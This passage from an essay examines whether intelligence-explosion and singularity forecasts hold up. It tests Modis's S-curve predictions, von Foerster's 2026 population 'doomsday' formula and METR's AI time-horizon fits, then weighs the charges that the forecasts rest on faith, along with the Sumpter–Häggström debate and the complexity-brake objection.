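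Vinge, who also replied to the chapter, asked a better question: how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. A ceiling on progress rules out the singularity only if it is below that requirement.

### How the forecasts turned out

Modis did name quantities and dates, so his forecasts can fail. He also had an earlier success. In the late 1980s, when others were predicting catastrophe, he fitted an S-curve to US AIDS deaths up to 1988 and concluded that they would level off at 2.3% of all deaths. The share did level off near there by 1995, before better drugs brought it down. By 1988, though, AIDS already accounted for close to 1% of US deaths, more than a third of his ceiling. The exponential and the S-curve differ by about half at that stage, so the slowdown was already visible in his data.

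Modis's forecasts in the 2012 chapter did much worse. He wrote that Internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. More than nine in ten people in both places are now online. He forecast that use in the rest of the world would grow from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. Even if everyone in the US and EU was among the roughly 6 billion people who used the Internet in 2025, about 70% of the rest of the world was online. Modis did expect Africa, China and India to catch up eventually, but only after a decade of slow growth. The number of users roughly doubled in the decade after 2012.

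Modis compared how well an exponential curve and a logistic (S-shaped) curve fit US gross domestic product (GDP), using chi-square, a measure of the total mismatch between curve and data. The logistic curve fit better, with a chi-square of 1,112 against 3,250 for the exponential. He concluded that the economy had almost reached the midpoint of its S-curve and that its growth would slow progressively from 2013 onward.

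A logistic curve can always fit at least as well as an exponential, because an exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling. A threefold improvement in fit is more than this extra freedom would normally bring, and it is good evidence that growth had slowed from its earlier rate, but poor evidence of a ceiling. If an economy's growth rate fell from 3.5% to 2% and stayed there, a logistic would also fit better for a while, even though the economy would never level off.

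US GDP seems to have followed neither the exponential nor the logistic curve since 2013. Adjusted for inflation, it was about a third larger in 2025 than in 2013, which is growth of roughly 2.4% a year. That is well below the average of a little over 3% between 1929 and 2013, so extending the old exponential would have given too high a figure. On a logistic curve, the economy should have added less output each year after the midpoint, but it added more per year, on average, than in the twelve years before 2013.

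Modis derived his factor of 14 from several cases, including oil and microprocessors. Total US oil production since 1859 had closely followed a logistic curve, and once such a curve passes its midpoint, yearly output can only fall. Hydraulic fracturing reversed the fall, and in 2018 yearly output passed its 1970 peak. For microprocessors, Modis relied on Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations and put the remaining growth at less than a factor of 8. His latest data point was an Intel processor with about 3 billion transistors, which implies a ceiling of roughly 25 billion. The M3 Max has nearly four times that many, although it also includes graphics circuits. Transistor counts did grow more slowly than doubling every two years, which would have produced about 140 billion by 2023.

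Modis argues that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, and that the steps become shorter as the larger curve nears its ceiling. This is his answer to Kurzweil's succession of paradigms, since it would let an observer predict the end of the whole chain. He applied the idea to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone longest without a successor, and the next two versions lasted little more than half as long. From these ratios he calculated that Windows technology would be 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012 and would end in the late 2020s. Then Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had. The method works only if the observer knows that the longest step is already past, which Modis had no way to know.

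He also expected people to stop wanting more computing power, just as drivers no longer ask for faster cars. Demand for chips to train and run AI models has instead grown.

### The right quantity and its price

Kurzweil replied, before these results were known, that Modis had tested the wrong quantities. He argued that GDP, AIDS and car accidents are not information technologies, and that the number of Internet users is obviously limited by the number of people. The transistor count, he said, belongs to a single paradigm, while his law concerns trends that outlast any one paradigm.

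Kurzweil is right that most of Modis's curves have no bearing on the law. But his reply is too convenient on GDP, because *The Singularity Is Near* charts US GDP as an exponential, and Modis had every right to check that. It is also risky to let the author of a law decide afterward which trends it covers. Kurzweil partly avoided this risk by committing in print to a specific measure, calculations per second per constant dollar.

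Graphics cards, the cheapest source of large amounts of arithmetic, allow a rough test. Nvidia's GTX 680, its leading gaming card in March 2012, performed about 3.1 trillion calculations per second and cost $499 at launch. The RTX 5090, launched in January 2025 at $1,999, performs about 105 trillion at the same precision. After adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 12 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2012, so the amount doubled about every three and a half years.

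Kurzweil wrote in 2012 that price-performance had improved several billion-fold since he was an undergraduate in the late 1960s, which is a doubling about every 17 months. At that pace, the gain between the two cards would have been more than 500-fold. The newer card also has special circuits for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use. These are up to about 16 times as fast, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

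Two cards from one company are a crude sample, and launch prices are not always what buyers pay, but the difference between 12 and 500 is too large for the choice of cards to explain. Computation has kept getting cheaper long after Modis's factor of 7 would have run out on the older trend. Kurzweil was therefore right about the direction, but his claim that the improvement was accelerating has held up poorly for general-purpose arithmetic.

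### Milestones since the Big Bang

Kurzweil's book also relied on data that Modis himself had assembled. Modis collected 302 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, from various scientists' timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters. He assumed that all 28 are equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, a milestone introduces twice as much change if the next one comes in half the time.

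He then fitted two curves to the change per milestone. In the exponential fit, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so each interval is less than half as long as the last. This fit puts the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. During 2022 there would be one every six days, and less than a year after that the total change would become infinite, because the fit is exponential in the number of milestones but hyperbolic in time. The logistic fit puts the next milestones in 2033, 2078, 2146, 2270 and 2515.

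The infinite change did not occur. That counts against the exponential fit, but hardly against Kurzweil, who in his *Response* calls a similar extension of his own milestone chart "utterly invalid". It is impossible to say whether the logistic fit is doing better. Modis argued in 2012 that there was no obvious candidate for the milestone due in 2009. Someone might now nominate the AI systems of the early 2020s, but they came more than a decade late for the exponential curve and about a decade early for the logistic one. There is no rule for what qualifies as a milestone, and by Modis's definition a milestone's size is unknown until the next one arrives.

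He acknowledges that one timeline came to him without dates, which he supplied himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses. In an afterword, he wonders whether there has been any acceleration at all, since people remember recent events better than distant ones, and that alone could produce the pattern. If it did, that would undermine both curves and his conclusion that the universe has roughly 15 billion years left.

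### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

World population offers a longer and cleaner test of curve-fitting, because the data are better and the critical date has passed. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, all from a department of electrical engineering, published their hyperbola in 1960. They had a reason to expect one. Most animals compete harder as their numbers grow, which slows growth down. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming nature, and its growth rate may rise with its size. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the resulting constants, which make the formula

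N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, interviewed, points out that the date had an error margin of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster chose the day because it was his birthday.

The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions. The last column is the yearly growth rate the formula requires, 0.99/(2026.87 − t).

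| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% |

For more than thirty years the formula's predictions were too low. Demographers had objected to it immediately. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) reproduces a report from *Science* that includes one of their arguments, that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that events would show the forecast to be unreliable in record time. It did fail, but much later than he expected.

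Sources disagree about when the formula began to fail. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that accuracy began to falter around 1993. The growth rates explain most of the difference. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* says the growth rate peaked in 1970. By the late 1970s it had dropped below the rate the formula requires, but population was so far ahead of the formula that it stayed above it until the mid-1990s. Umpleby's 1987 report that population was "still ahead of schedule" was true of the total, but the formula by then required growth of 2.5% a year, and the actual rate was about 1.8%.

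The population growth rate was roughly 1.2% by the early 2000s, and it was 0.8% in the year to October 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. Cohen says, "He didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." More people may have led to better technology, and may still do so, but the link from better technology to more people broke down.

Von Foerster and his colleagues answered their critics in 1962 with an article contrasting "projections" with "forecasts", which is a fair distinction. They had calculated what would happen if population kept growing as it had. That conditional statement is still true, but we can't tell from it whether the condition will hold.

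### What a good fit can show

As a kind of test on past data, the 1960 paper calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted the critical date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) casts doubt on this apparent confirmation. It refits the data from 10,000 BCE onward and finds a break around 1700, when growth suddenly became about four times as fast. The curve for the period before the break reaches infinity in the year 3130. On these data, nobody in 1700 could have inferred the date implied by later growth, because the population figures did not yet reflect the Industrial Revolution.

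Yakovenko plots one divided by population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line, so departures are easy to see. The line is straight from about 1800 to 2000, on course to reach zero in 2030, but it bends after 2000. Johansen and Sornette, using data up to 2000, had put the critical date at 2052, plus or minus ten years. They also tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got a reasonable fit each time by adjusting the exponent. Two centuries of nearly perfect agreement showed that growth had been faster than exponential but left the critical date uncertain by decades, and that date became irrelevant once the trend bent.

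Forecasts are no more reliable when the curve includes a slowdown. Yakovenko added a term that turns the infinity into a peak. The resulting curve fits world population well from 1700 to 2023 and reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030. According to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), the United Nations projection was already 8.30 billion for July 2026 and 9 billion by 2037. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, but the difference is small compared with annual growth of 69 million people. The forecast of the peak appears to have failed within about a year of publication.

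Modis's curves for population show how hard it is to estimate a ceiling from early data. He fitted one S-curve to the years 1900 to 2009 and found "exemplary" agreement, with a ceiling of no more than 10 billion, judging by his chart. He fitted another to the last two thousand years and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion by the year 2700, give or take 75%. (He also says that population has reached 23% of that ceiling, which is wrong, because 6 billion is about a third of one percent of 1.75 trillion.) The two ceilings differ by a factor of more than a hundred, though he used the same formula and changed only the starting date. Kurzweil's critics and supporters both rely on this kind of inference whenever they use the shape of a curve that is still rising to argue that a limit does or doesn't exist.

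A good fit describes the past compactly and can rule out some alternatives. The population data before 1970 rule out constant exponential growth, and the GDP data rule out growth at an unchanged rate. A forecast made in advance deserves some trust if it is consistent with new data, as Modis's AIDS forecast was. But a fit cannot show that the conditions behind the trend will last. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in the *Science* report, blames the population forecast's failure on "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Growth rates deserve at least as much attention as levels, since they revealed the change in the population trend about twenty years before levels did.

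The same dispute has resumed over AI itself. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures how long a software task a model can complete on its own with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a human would need, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) calls the result the model's time horizon. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. METR fitted an exponential to the rise in time horizons and saw no sign of a slowdown. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves instead and forecasts a plateau in the near future. An S-curve had the smallest error of the three forms of growth the paper tried within its model, but this fit can't be compared directly with METR's because the two minimize different measures of error.

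That analysis uses two S-curves. The curve for the models' basic ability passed its steepest point just after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the models that reason at length before they answer. Reasoning has driven most of the improvement since, and its curve had not yet reached its steepest point when the paper appeared in February 2026. Its ceiling is therefore estimated from the early part of the curve, where Modis's table shows that such estimates are least reliable. The first curve leveled off just as a new method took over, which is the pattern Kurzweil describes for computing hardware. Forecasting a plateau requires assuming that no third method will follow, and fitting curves to the first two cannot test that assumption.

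## The charge that the forecasts are faith or pseudo-science

In his chapter of the Springer volume, Modis also wrote that Kurzweil and his followers indulge in "some sort of pseudo-science", a charge that does not depend on Modis's own curves. Other critics have called belief in the singularity a religion, an act of faith, or a habit of treating a mere possibility as a fact. These charges concern the forecasters' reasoning, not the hypothesis itself.

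In a comment on Muehlhauser's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), a list of objections and answers on the web forum LessWrong, a reader called antigonus said that if such criticism undermines the arguments for an explosion, readers should return to the probability they gave the idea before they heard those arguments. That probability may be low, but the criticism gives no reason to go below it.

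### The practices Modis finds missing

Modis says Kurzweil's camp tends to overlook four scientific practices: focusing on natural laws, defining terms precisely, checking data meticulously and estimating uncertainties. Much of this criticism is fair. Sandberg found nine meanings of "singularity" in use. Kurzweil's milestones depend on who chooses them, and in a 2009 interview he gave the date of the singularity as "2045, give or take".

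Modis also objects to Kurzweil's citing of famous names in his book. Kurzweil quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who said that accelerating progress "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity". Modis takes the word "appearance" to hint at an illusion, but whether or not he is right, the remark is not evidence about the future.

A subject can be fit for science even if some work on it is careless. Muehlhauser and Salamon defined intelligence and refused to be 90% confident in either direction, so most of the charge does not apply to them. It applies in part to Modis, who used a timeline made of his own guesses. He writes that horizons of several hundred years are more appropriate for fantasy, yet he uses a logistic fit to date a milestone to 2515. He also recalls that the BBC program *Horizon* found his publications on the subject "too speculative".

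### A religious vision

Horgan borrowed the phrase "the rapture for nerds" from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. In some Christian beliefs, the rapture is the moment when Jesus takes the faithful to heaven. In the passage that The Dish reprinted, Horgan calls the yearning for transcendence "all too understandable" in a world with so many serious problems. He was less gentle in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, where he called the 2008 Singularity Summit "a revival meeting for the faithful".

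According to IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, Horgan's scientific argument rests on the neural code, the unknown rules by which brain activity carries thoughts and memories. He considers this the hardest problem in science. His original article, *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), cites the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, who says that every brain is unique and changes constantly with experience. Copying a mind into a computer would therefore be extremely difficult.

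This is a good argument against early uploading. It also counts against the "bionic brain boosting" that Horgan says is part of most versions of the singularity in Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*. It does not apply to Good's machine, because engineers built today's language models without deciphering the neural code.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot makes the religious comparison in more detail in *Software Immortals* (2012), where she calls the outlook of Kurzweil and several other futurists "techno-supernaturalism". Kurzweil writes that the singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly, and St Anselm wrote the same of the light in which God dwells. Bostrom imagines a posthuman bliss beyond human comprehension, and the medieval rabbi Maimonides described the bliss of the world to come in the same way.

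Resemblances like these prove little, so Proudfoot also looks for faith in a stricter sense, holding a belief while seeing that it appears false or unjustified. She finds it in Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern of information, which could survive death as a computer file. On this view, two running copies of the file would each be the original person, and so the same person as each other, even if one were on the web and the other in a robot near a distant star. Kurzweil concedes that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, but he still writes, "Despite these dilemmas my personal philosophy remains based on patternism."

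That is a real inconsistency, but keeping a theory that has an unsolved problem is not always faith. Astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity for decades after finding that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit it. In any case, the inconsistency concerns survival after death. Proudfoot argues that even if Kurzweil's technological predictions were broadly accurate, they could not justify his forecast of immortal software people. She also suggests that the singularity can serve as therapy for the fear of death, and adds in a footnote that this "does not falsify the Singularity hypothesis".

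One of Proudfoot's points does concern machines that outpace people. Bostrom had argued that if Moore's law held, AI would double in speed at least every two years, and would think more than a hundred times faster within fourteen years of reaching human level. Proudfoot answers that Moore was writing about chips and gave no reason to expect thought to speed up too. Her objection is weaker than it looks, because a program that already thinks at human speed should run faster on a faster chip, though it might not think better.

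In a reply printed after Proudfoot's chapter, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen accepts the parallel with religion. He thinks belief in an afterlife is so widespread that even a staunch atheist cannot escape its influence. He disagrees with her about personal identity, accusing her of "analytic nitpicking". He thinks a person stays the same person through continuity, as he has over the past 40 years, rather than by meeting a logician's definition. A mind re-created decades after death would lack that continuity, but someone whose body parts were gradually replaced with electronics might keep it. Neither he nor Proudfoot discusses whether machines would design better machines.

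### The argument that belief is "fideistic"

The next chapter of the volume does take on Good's hypothesis. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argue that believers are fideists, people who believe something with little or no evidence for it. The argument goes as follows:

1. The singularity is like the Resurrection in being weighty, unseen and remote in time. The comparison concerns only these features, and the three authors do not call the singularity supernatural. They define it as the arrival, within a century, of machines vastly more intelligent than people.
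2. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm ranked propositions by how well supported they are. In the middle are "counterbalanced" propositions, on which a rational person would not bet either way. Above them come the probable, those beyond reasonable doubt, the evident and the certain.
3. Belief in such an event can have one of three bases. Rationalists have a valid deductive argument whose premises are all at least probable. Empiricists have direct perception of the thing. Fideists believe even though every argument they have contains a premise that is counterbalanced or worse.
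4. The main argument for the singularity is Chalmers's, which goes from AI to AI+ to AI++. It is valid, so everything depends on its premises.
5. Those premises are not even probable, so believers are neither rationalists nor empiricists.

The argument depends mostly on its last step. The authors say that the first premise, that there will be AI, is not certain, because human minds might perform computations that no ordinary computer can. They think a reasonable person can hold this view, so the premise is not beyond reasonable doubt either. They also say it is not evident, because in 2012 they saw no sign of human-level AI. They wrote that a sharp toddler made "a mockery" of any machine's command of language, and that no machine could turn mathematical specifications into programs even at the level of an introductory class.

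They again cite slow progress as a reason to think the premises are not probable, but concede that this "isn't much of an argument". They then argue that nobody can know that machines more intelligent than people are probable without knowing what the difference in intelligence would consist of. They searched the advocates' writings for an account of this difference and found none. They don't count speed as such a difference, because people would not be much impressed by aliens who played perfect chess merely by running a known method on faster hardware.

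The evidence from 2012 is out of date because language models now hold long conversations and write programs far beyond classroom exercises. Vinge, replying to the chapter, already thought the programming task sounded "doable" with the software of the time. The chapter has therefore lost its main evidence against the first premise, but whether AI would lead to AI++ remains open.

Their demand for an account of the difference is also too strict. Good defined his machine by its performance, as one that would far surpass people at every intellectual activity. The authors want the machine to differ in which functions it can compute, a standard Chalmers rejected in his reply to Bringsjord. Vinge gives a definite example, a machine that passes Turing's test of human-like conversation and then runs much faster. He calls this "weak superhumanity" and expects superhuman intelligence to involve much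 more.

The critics' position is also hard to disprove. They expected computers to coordinate every vehicle on the planet soon, but said in advance that such machines would be "just fast processors". A critic who attributes every achievement to speed never has to admit that a machine is ultraintelligent.

Chisholm's scale causes a further problem. Suppose each of Chalmers's three premises has a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it. Each is then probable, so a believer meets the weakest rationalist standard. Yet the chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 22% and thinks it worth preparing for does not believe that it will happen, so the charge of fideism does not apply to that person. Nor does it apply to Chalmers, as his critics nearly acknowledge, because he allowed centuries for an explosion to happen,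 while they allow only one century.

The futurist Michael Anissimov, in a second reply, attacks the idea that minds exceed ordinary computers. He sees it as a rationalization of human exceptionalism that conflicts with decades of cognitive science. But the authors needed only the bare possibility that the idea is true to show that the first premise is not certain. His reply is more effective against their next step, because a doubt needs some support to be reasonable.

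Vinge argues, more usefully, that pure rationalism is little use outside mathematics, and that people planning for an uncertain technology should write several scenarios and watch for the symptoms and benchmarks that would distinguish them. He does not mind if some of the people involved are "somewhat fideistic", because entrepreneurs without faith would fail less often but would also miss or postpone many innovations. That reason for tolerating faith applies to people who build things but not to forecasters.

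### When the "if" disappears

The philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann had made a different objection five years earlier, in *If and Then* (2007). He argued that people begin with a technology that might be possible, then drop the "if" and treat its consequences as demanding attention now. He was writing about the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement, but he applied the point to machine intelligence too.

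He gives the example of research on aging. He accepts that if a treatment could make people immortal, they would have to ask whether withholding it amounted to murder. But he objects when this turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, however remote its success may be.

Rapid progress makes it easier to drop the "if" from a forecast. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, devices that let paralyzed people spell out words. Their speed had risen from 2 bits per minute in 2002 to 40, and according to the minutes, a similar rate of progress might bring the devices close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. That did not happen, but in 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words per minute, roughly half the speed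 of conversation. The prospect was therefore less remote than Nordmann's tone implied.

Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first became convinced that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. He thinks Bostrom reversed this order for AI. Bostrom had written that to assume AI is impossible or thousands of years away is "at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption", and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann says this treats uncertainty as equal probability and puts the burden of proof on doubters, as creationists do. He overstates Bostrom's claim, since people can consider a possibility without thinking it as likely as not. But he is right that showing something could happen does not establish how likely it is.

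Nordmann's objection applies to people who go straight from "if machines could design better machines" to what humanity must do before such machines arrive. Good's hypothesis is itself a conditional, so in that form it isn't open to the objection.

Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce and that people waste it on incredible futures. One answer is that a terrible outcome can justify preparation even when it is unlikely, which is why people insure their houses. But insurers have data on fires, and without some estimate of probability, the same argument would justify preparing for any imaginable disaster. The philosopher Armin Grunwald takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about technology if the people doing it make clear what kind of knowledge it is, and he would call the result explorative philosophy, not applied ethics.

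Muehlhauser's list includes a related complaint by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said that being able to visualize a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. Pinker's examples were domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars. Muehlhauser answers that the issue is probability, not literary genre, and that there are "good scientific and philosophical reasons" to expect a singularity, but he does not list them there. He answers only "Not true" to the objection that we would have seen an explosion by now if one were possible.

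Muehlhauser is more candid about the demand for evidence. He calls the evidence in one of Bostrom's papers "old and incomplete", and says that even the work in progress would not be enough. One reader, Antigonus, thought the post read like "singularity apologetics". Another complained that it gave the impression that no criticism would appear until Muehlhauser had an answer to it.

Thorstad later made the same complaint as Pinker, but against a more careful book, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, many of Bostrom's examples plausibly describe AI improving rapidly, but Thorstad finds no evidence in them that it will.

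### Chariots and climate models

In October 2013 two mathematicians in Sweden argued over whether the intelligence explosion hypothesis belongs to science. Olle Häggström, who took the hypothesis seriously, invited David Sumpter of Uppsala University to attack it on his blog. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, Sumpter (2013) used "nonsense" to mean that the advocates' arguments had no connection with data, though he found nothing logically wrong with them.

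Sumpter imagines a Mesopotamian who sees the first chariot 5,000 years ago and predicts vehicles without horses, then flying ones, then bombs that can destroy a city. All of these predictions come true, but Sumpter says the neighbors are still right to call them nonsense, because a chariot is no evidence for flying bombers. A four-wheeled wagon is far more likely given the same evidence, and whoever builds one has advanced science. In 2013, his equivalents of the wagon included a phone that could do more on request than call his wife, and a person-sized robot that could walk for two minutes in a small gust of wind.

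The story usefully shows that a forecast can be true and still be unfounded. But the wagon and the bomber are not rival explanations of the same facts, and people eventually built both. In almost any field, a forecast for next year is safer than one for next century, but that alone does not make the longer forecast unscientific.

Häggström (2013) replied the next day in *No nonsense*. He attributed two claims to Sumpter, that an intelligence explosion is not a scientific topic and that it is very unlikely, and pointed out that neither implies the other. He disputed the second with an example from his own running. He had finished the Gothenburg half marathon in all 16 of his attempts, so he estimated a 97% chance of finishing the next one and a 99.5% chance of completing its first 500 meters. The whole race is many times harder than the first 500 meters, but he was only slightly less likely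 to finish it.

Sumpter answered in the comments that he had never meant to call an explosion unlikely. He also pointed out that a runner's past races provide a tested model. For an explosion, he did not know whether to start from bioengineering, Moore's law or programs that play *Jeopardy!*, and only some of the plausible models predict one.

On the first claim, Häggström accepted Sumpter's criterion that scientists make models, test the predictions against data and revise the models. He said that work on the intelligence explosion does use data, including Moore's law, the fact that intelligent life has arisen at least once, and research on human biases. Nobody in 2013 could directly test the statement that an explosion is likely around 2100, but the same is true of long-range climate projections, which scientists accept because they deduce them from things they can test, such as the greenhouse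 effect and the carbon cycle.

Häggström conceded that climate projections stand on "incomparably firmer ground", which he said was because climate science is the older field. Sumpter replied that climate science is better developed because it has more data, not because people have had longer to think. Häggström's examples support Sumpter, since none of them measures whether gains in an AI's ability carry over to the design of the next AI, as Chalmers's argument requires. Häggström called a version of this question a key part of the problem. His comparison with climate science therefore shows that the hypothesis can be scientific, but gives little reason to believe it.

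Sumpter wanted forecasters to work more like Darwin, who spent years collecting observations before he sketched a tree of life. But Sumpter's own reading of the data was poor. He advised Häggström to visit a machine learning conference, saying that computer science was in crisis over its "lack of progress" in the area. A year earlier, a neural network from the University of Toronto had won the leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

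A commenter called AlphaCeph suggested that the real disagreement was about what people risk by waiting for data. Scientists discourage grand theories that go beyond the data, and in most fields people lose nothing by waiting. That would change with a technology that people could not control once they had built it. Häggström agreed, and also noted that climate research received at least 1,000 times as much money as research on this question. The risk of waiting is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not make an intelligence explosion any more probable.

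### What each version rules out

The claim that an intelligence explosion will happen someday cannot be refuted, because the explosion could always come later, although a single explosion would refute the claim that one will never happen. To make a testable forecast, an advocate has to name something observable and say when to look for it.

| Version | What would count against it | Position in late 2026 |
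|---|---|---|
| There will be an explosion someday | Nothing | Cannot fail |
| Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | No such machine by the end of 2000 | Failed |
| Good's claim that such a machine would set off an explosion | The machine exists, but progress does not speed up | Untested |
| Chalmers's claim that AI+ would follow AI within decades | Decades of AI without AI+ | Untested, and he can cite a "defeater" |
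| Vinge's expectation of a singularity by 2030 | None by the end of 2030 | Open, though people may disagree about what counts |
| Chalmers's claim that an ability such as programming amplifies itself | Better programming systems fail to build proportionately better successors | Testable with existing systems |

To be testable, a forecast needs a measurable outcome as well as a date. Kurzweil expects the singularity around 2045 and describes it as a "rupture in the fabric of human history", but two observers in 2046 could easily disagree about whether that had happened. The word "likely" also makes a forecast harder to refute. If 2100 passes without an explosion, that will not refute someone who said only that one was likely by then, although a long series of such misses would discredit the forecaster.

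Some recent claims include no quantity that anyone could check. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) dispute this in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Anthropic was more specific. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027 and listed their abilities, which included matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Detailed scenarios can also be checked. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), the interviewer revisited an essay that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate".

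These forecasts test how capable AI becomes, not whether an intelligence explosion occurs. In the discussion under Muehlhauser's list, one reader wrote that a forecast several decades long with no clear milestones "is equivalent to a wild guess". Another responded with milestones, including original work such as mathematical proofs, answers to questions in ordinary language, and automatic bug fixing. AI systems now do all of these things, which is evidence that the first premise of Chalmers's argument was right, but AI would also have passed these milestones by improving at a steady rate.

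### Motives

A scientific theory can have religious overtones and still succeed, as the Big Bang theory did. In 1931 the physicist Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it resembled the biblical creation. In 1964 astronomers detected microwave radiation that persuaded most of them that the universe had a hot, dense beginning, and the resemblance had no bearing on that evidence.

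Motives matter when readers have to rely on a forecaster's judgment. Someone who longs for a particular future may choose milestones that point to it or explain away a missed date. Kurzweil holds to a theory of survival despite admitting its difficulties, which is a reason to look closely at where his technological forecasts depend on his own selection of evidence. His loyalty to that theory doesn't cast doubt on figures anyone can look up, such as the price of a computer chip.

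The same caution applies to skeptics. Proudfoot reports that some AI researchers feared that talk of the singularity would harm their field by exaggerating its successes, and that McDermott wished Kurzweil "would stop writing these books!" Horgan, however, has admitted to a motive that runs against his skepticism. At 62, with gray hair and a bad knee, he wrote that part of him "wants very much to believe" that the singularity is near.

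## The argument that progress slows as problems grow harder

The most substantial argument against an intelligence explosion is that each advance in AI uses up some of the easy problems and leaves harder ones, so machines that improved one another might do so more and more slowly. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a version of this argument in 2011. Two Italian cognitive scientists expressed another version in equations for the Springer volume, and David Thorstad gave the argument its fullest form in 2024.

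### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* for *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, in answer to Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) summarizes their argument, human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating brains, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

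The "complexity brake" applies mainly to understanding the brain. The argument, as quoted by the economist Arnold Kling in *The Complexity Brake*, is that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. *Existential risk from AI*, a page of reading notes, includes the further point that breakthroughs in fields such as neuroscience and nuclear fusion are irregular and do not arrive when predicted. The argument also holds that duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes a comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together.

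A week later, in *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not seem to have read the book whose title he had parodied. His better argument addressed Allen and Greaves's claim that evolution precisely shaped every structure in the brain for a particular purpose. Kurzweil answered that the genome is too small to specify that much design. He estimated that its roughly 800 million bytes would compress to 50 million, only half of which describe the brain. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome must specify patterns that repeat many times.

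The program that trains a large language model is short enough for one engineer to read, but it produces a network of billions of numbers whose workings researchers only partly understand. Allen and Greaves were therefore right that understanding comes slowly, but wrong that nobody could write the software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". The complexity brake slows AI only where AI depends on such understanding, and the engineers who built language models mostly did without it.

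### A model in which problems multiply

In *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, a chapter of the Springer volume, Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti accept that human-like AI is possible but doubt that progress toward it will accelerate, because each solved part of intelligence reveals new parts to solve. For example, when neuroscientists found cells in the visual cortex that respond to the orientation of lines, the discovery looked like a first step to artificial vision, but those cells turned out to do a small and simple part of the work of vision.

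Their model adds up the gaps between an AI system and a reference level of performance, one gap for each component of intelligence:

D = e^(−s₁/a) + e^(−s₂/a) + e^(−s₃/a) + …

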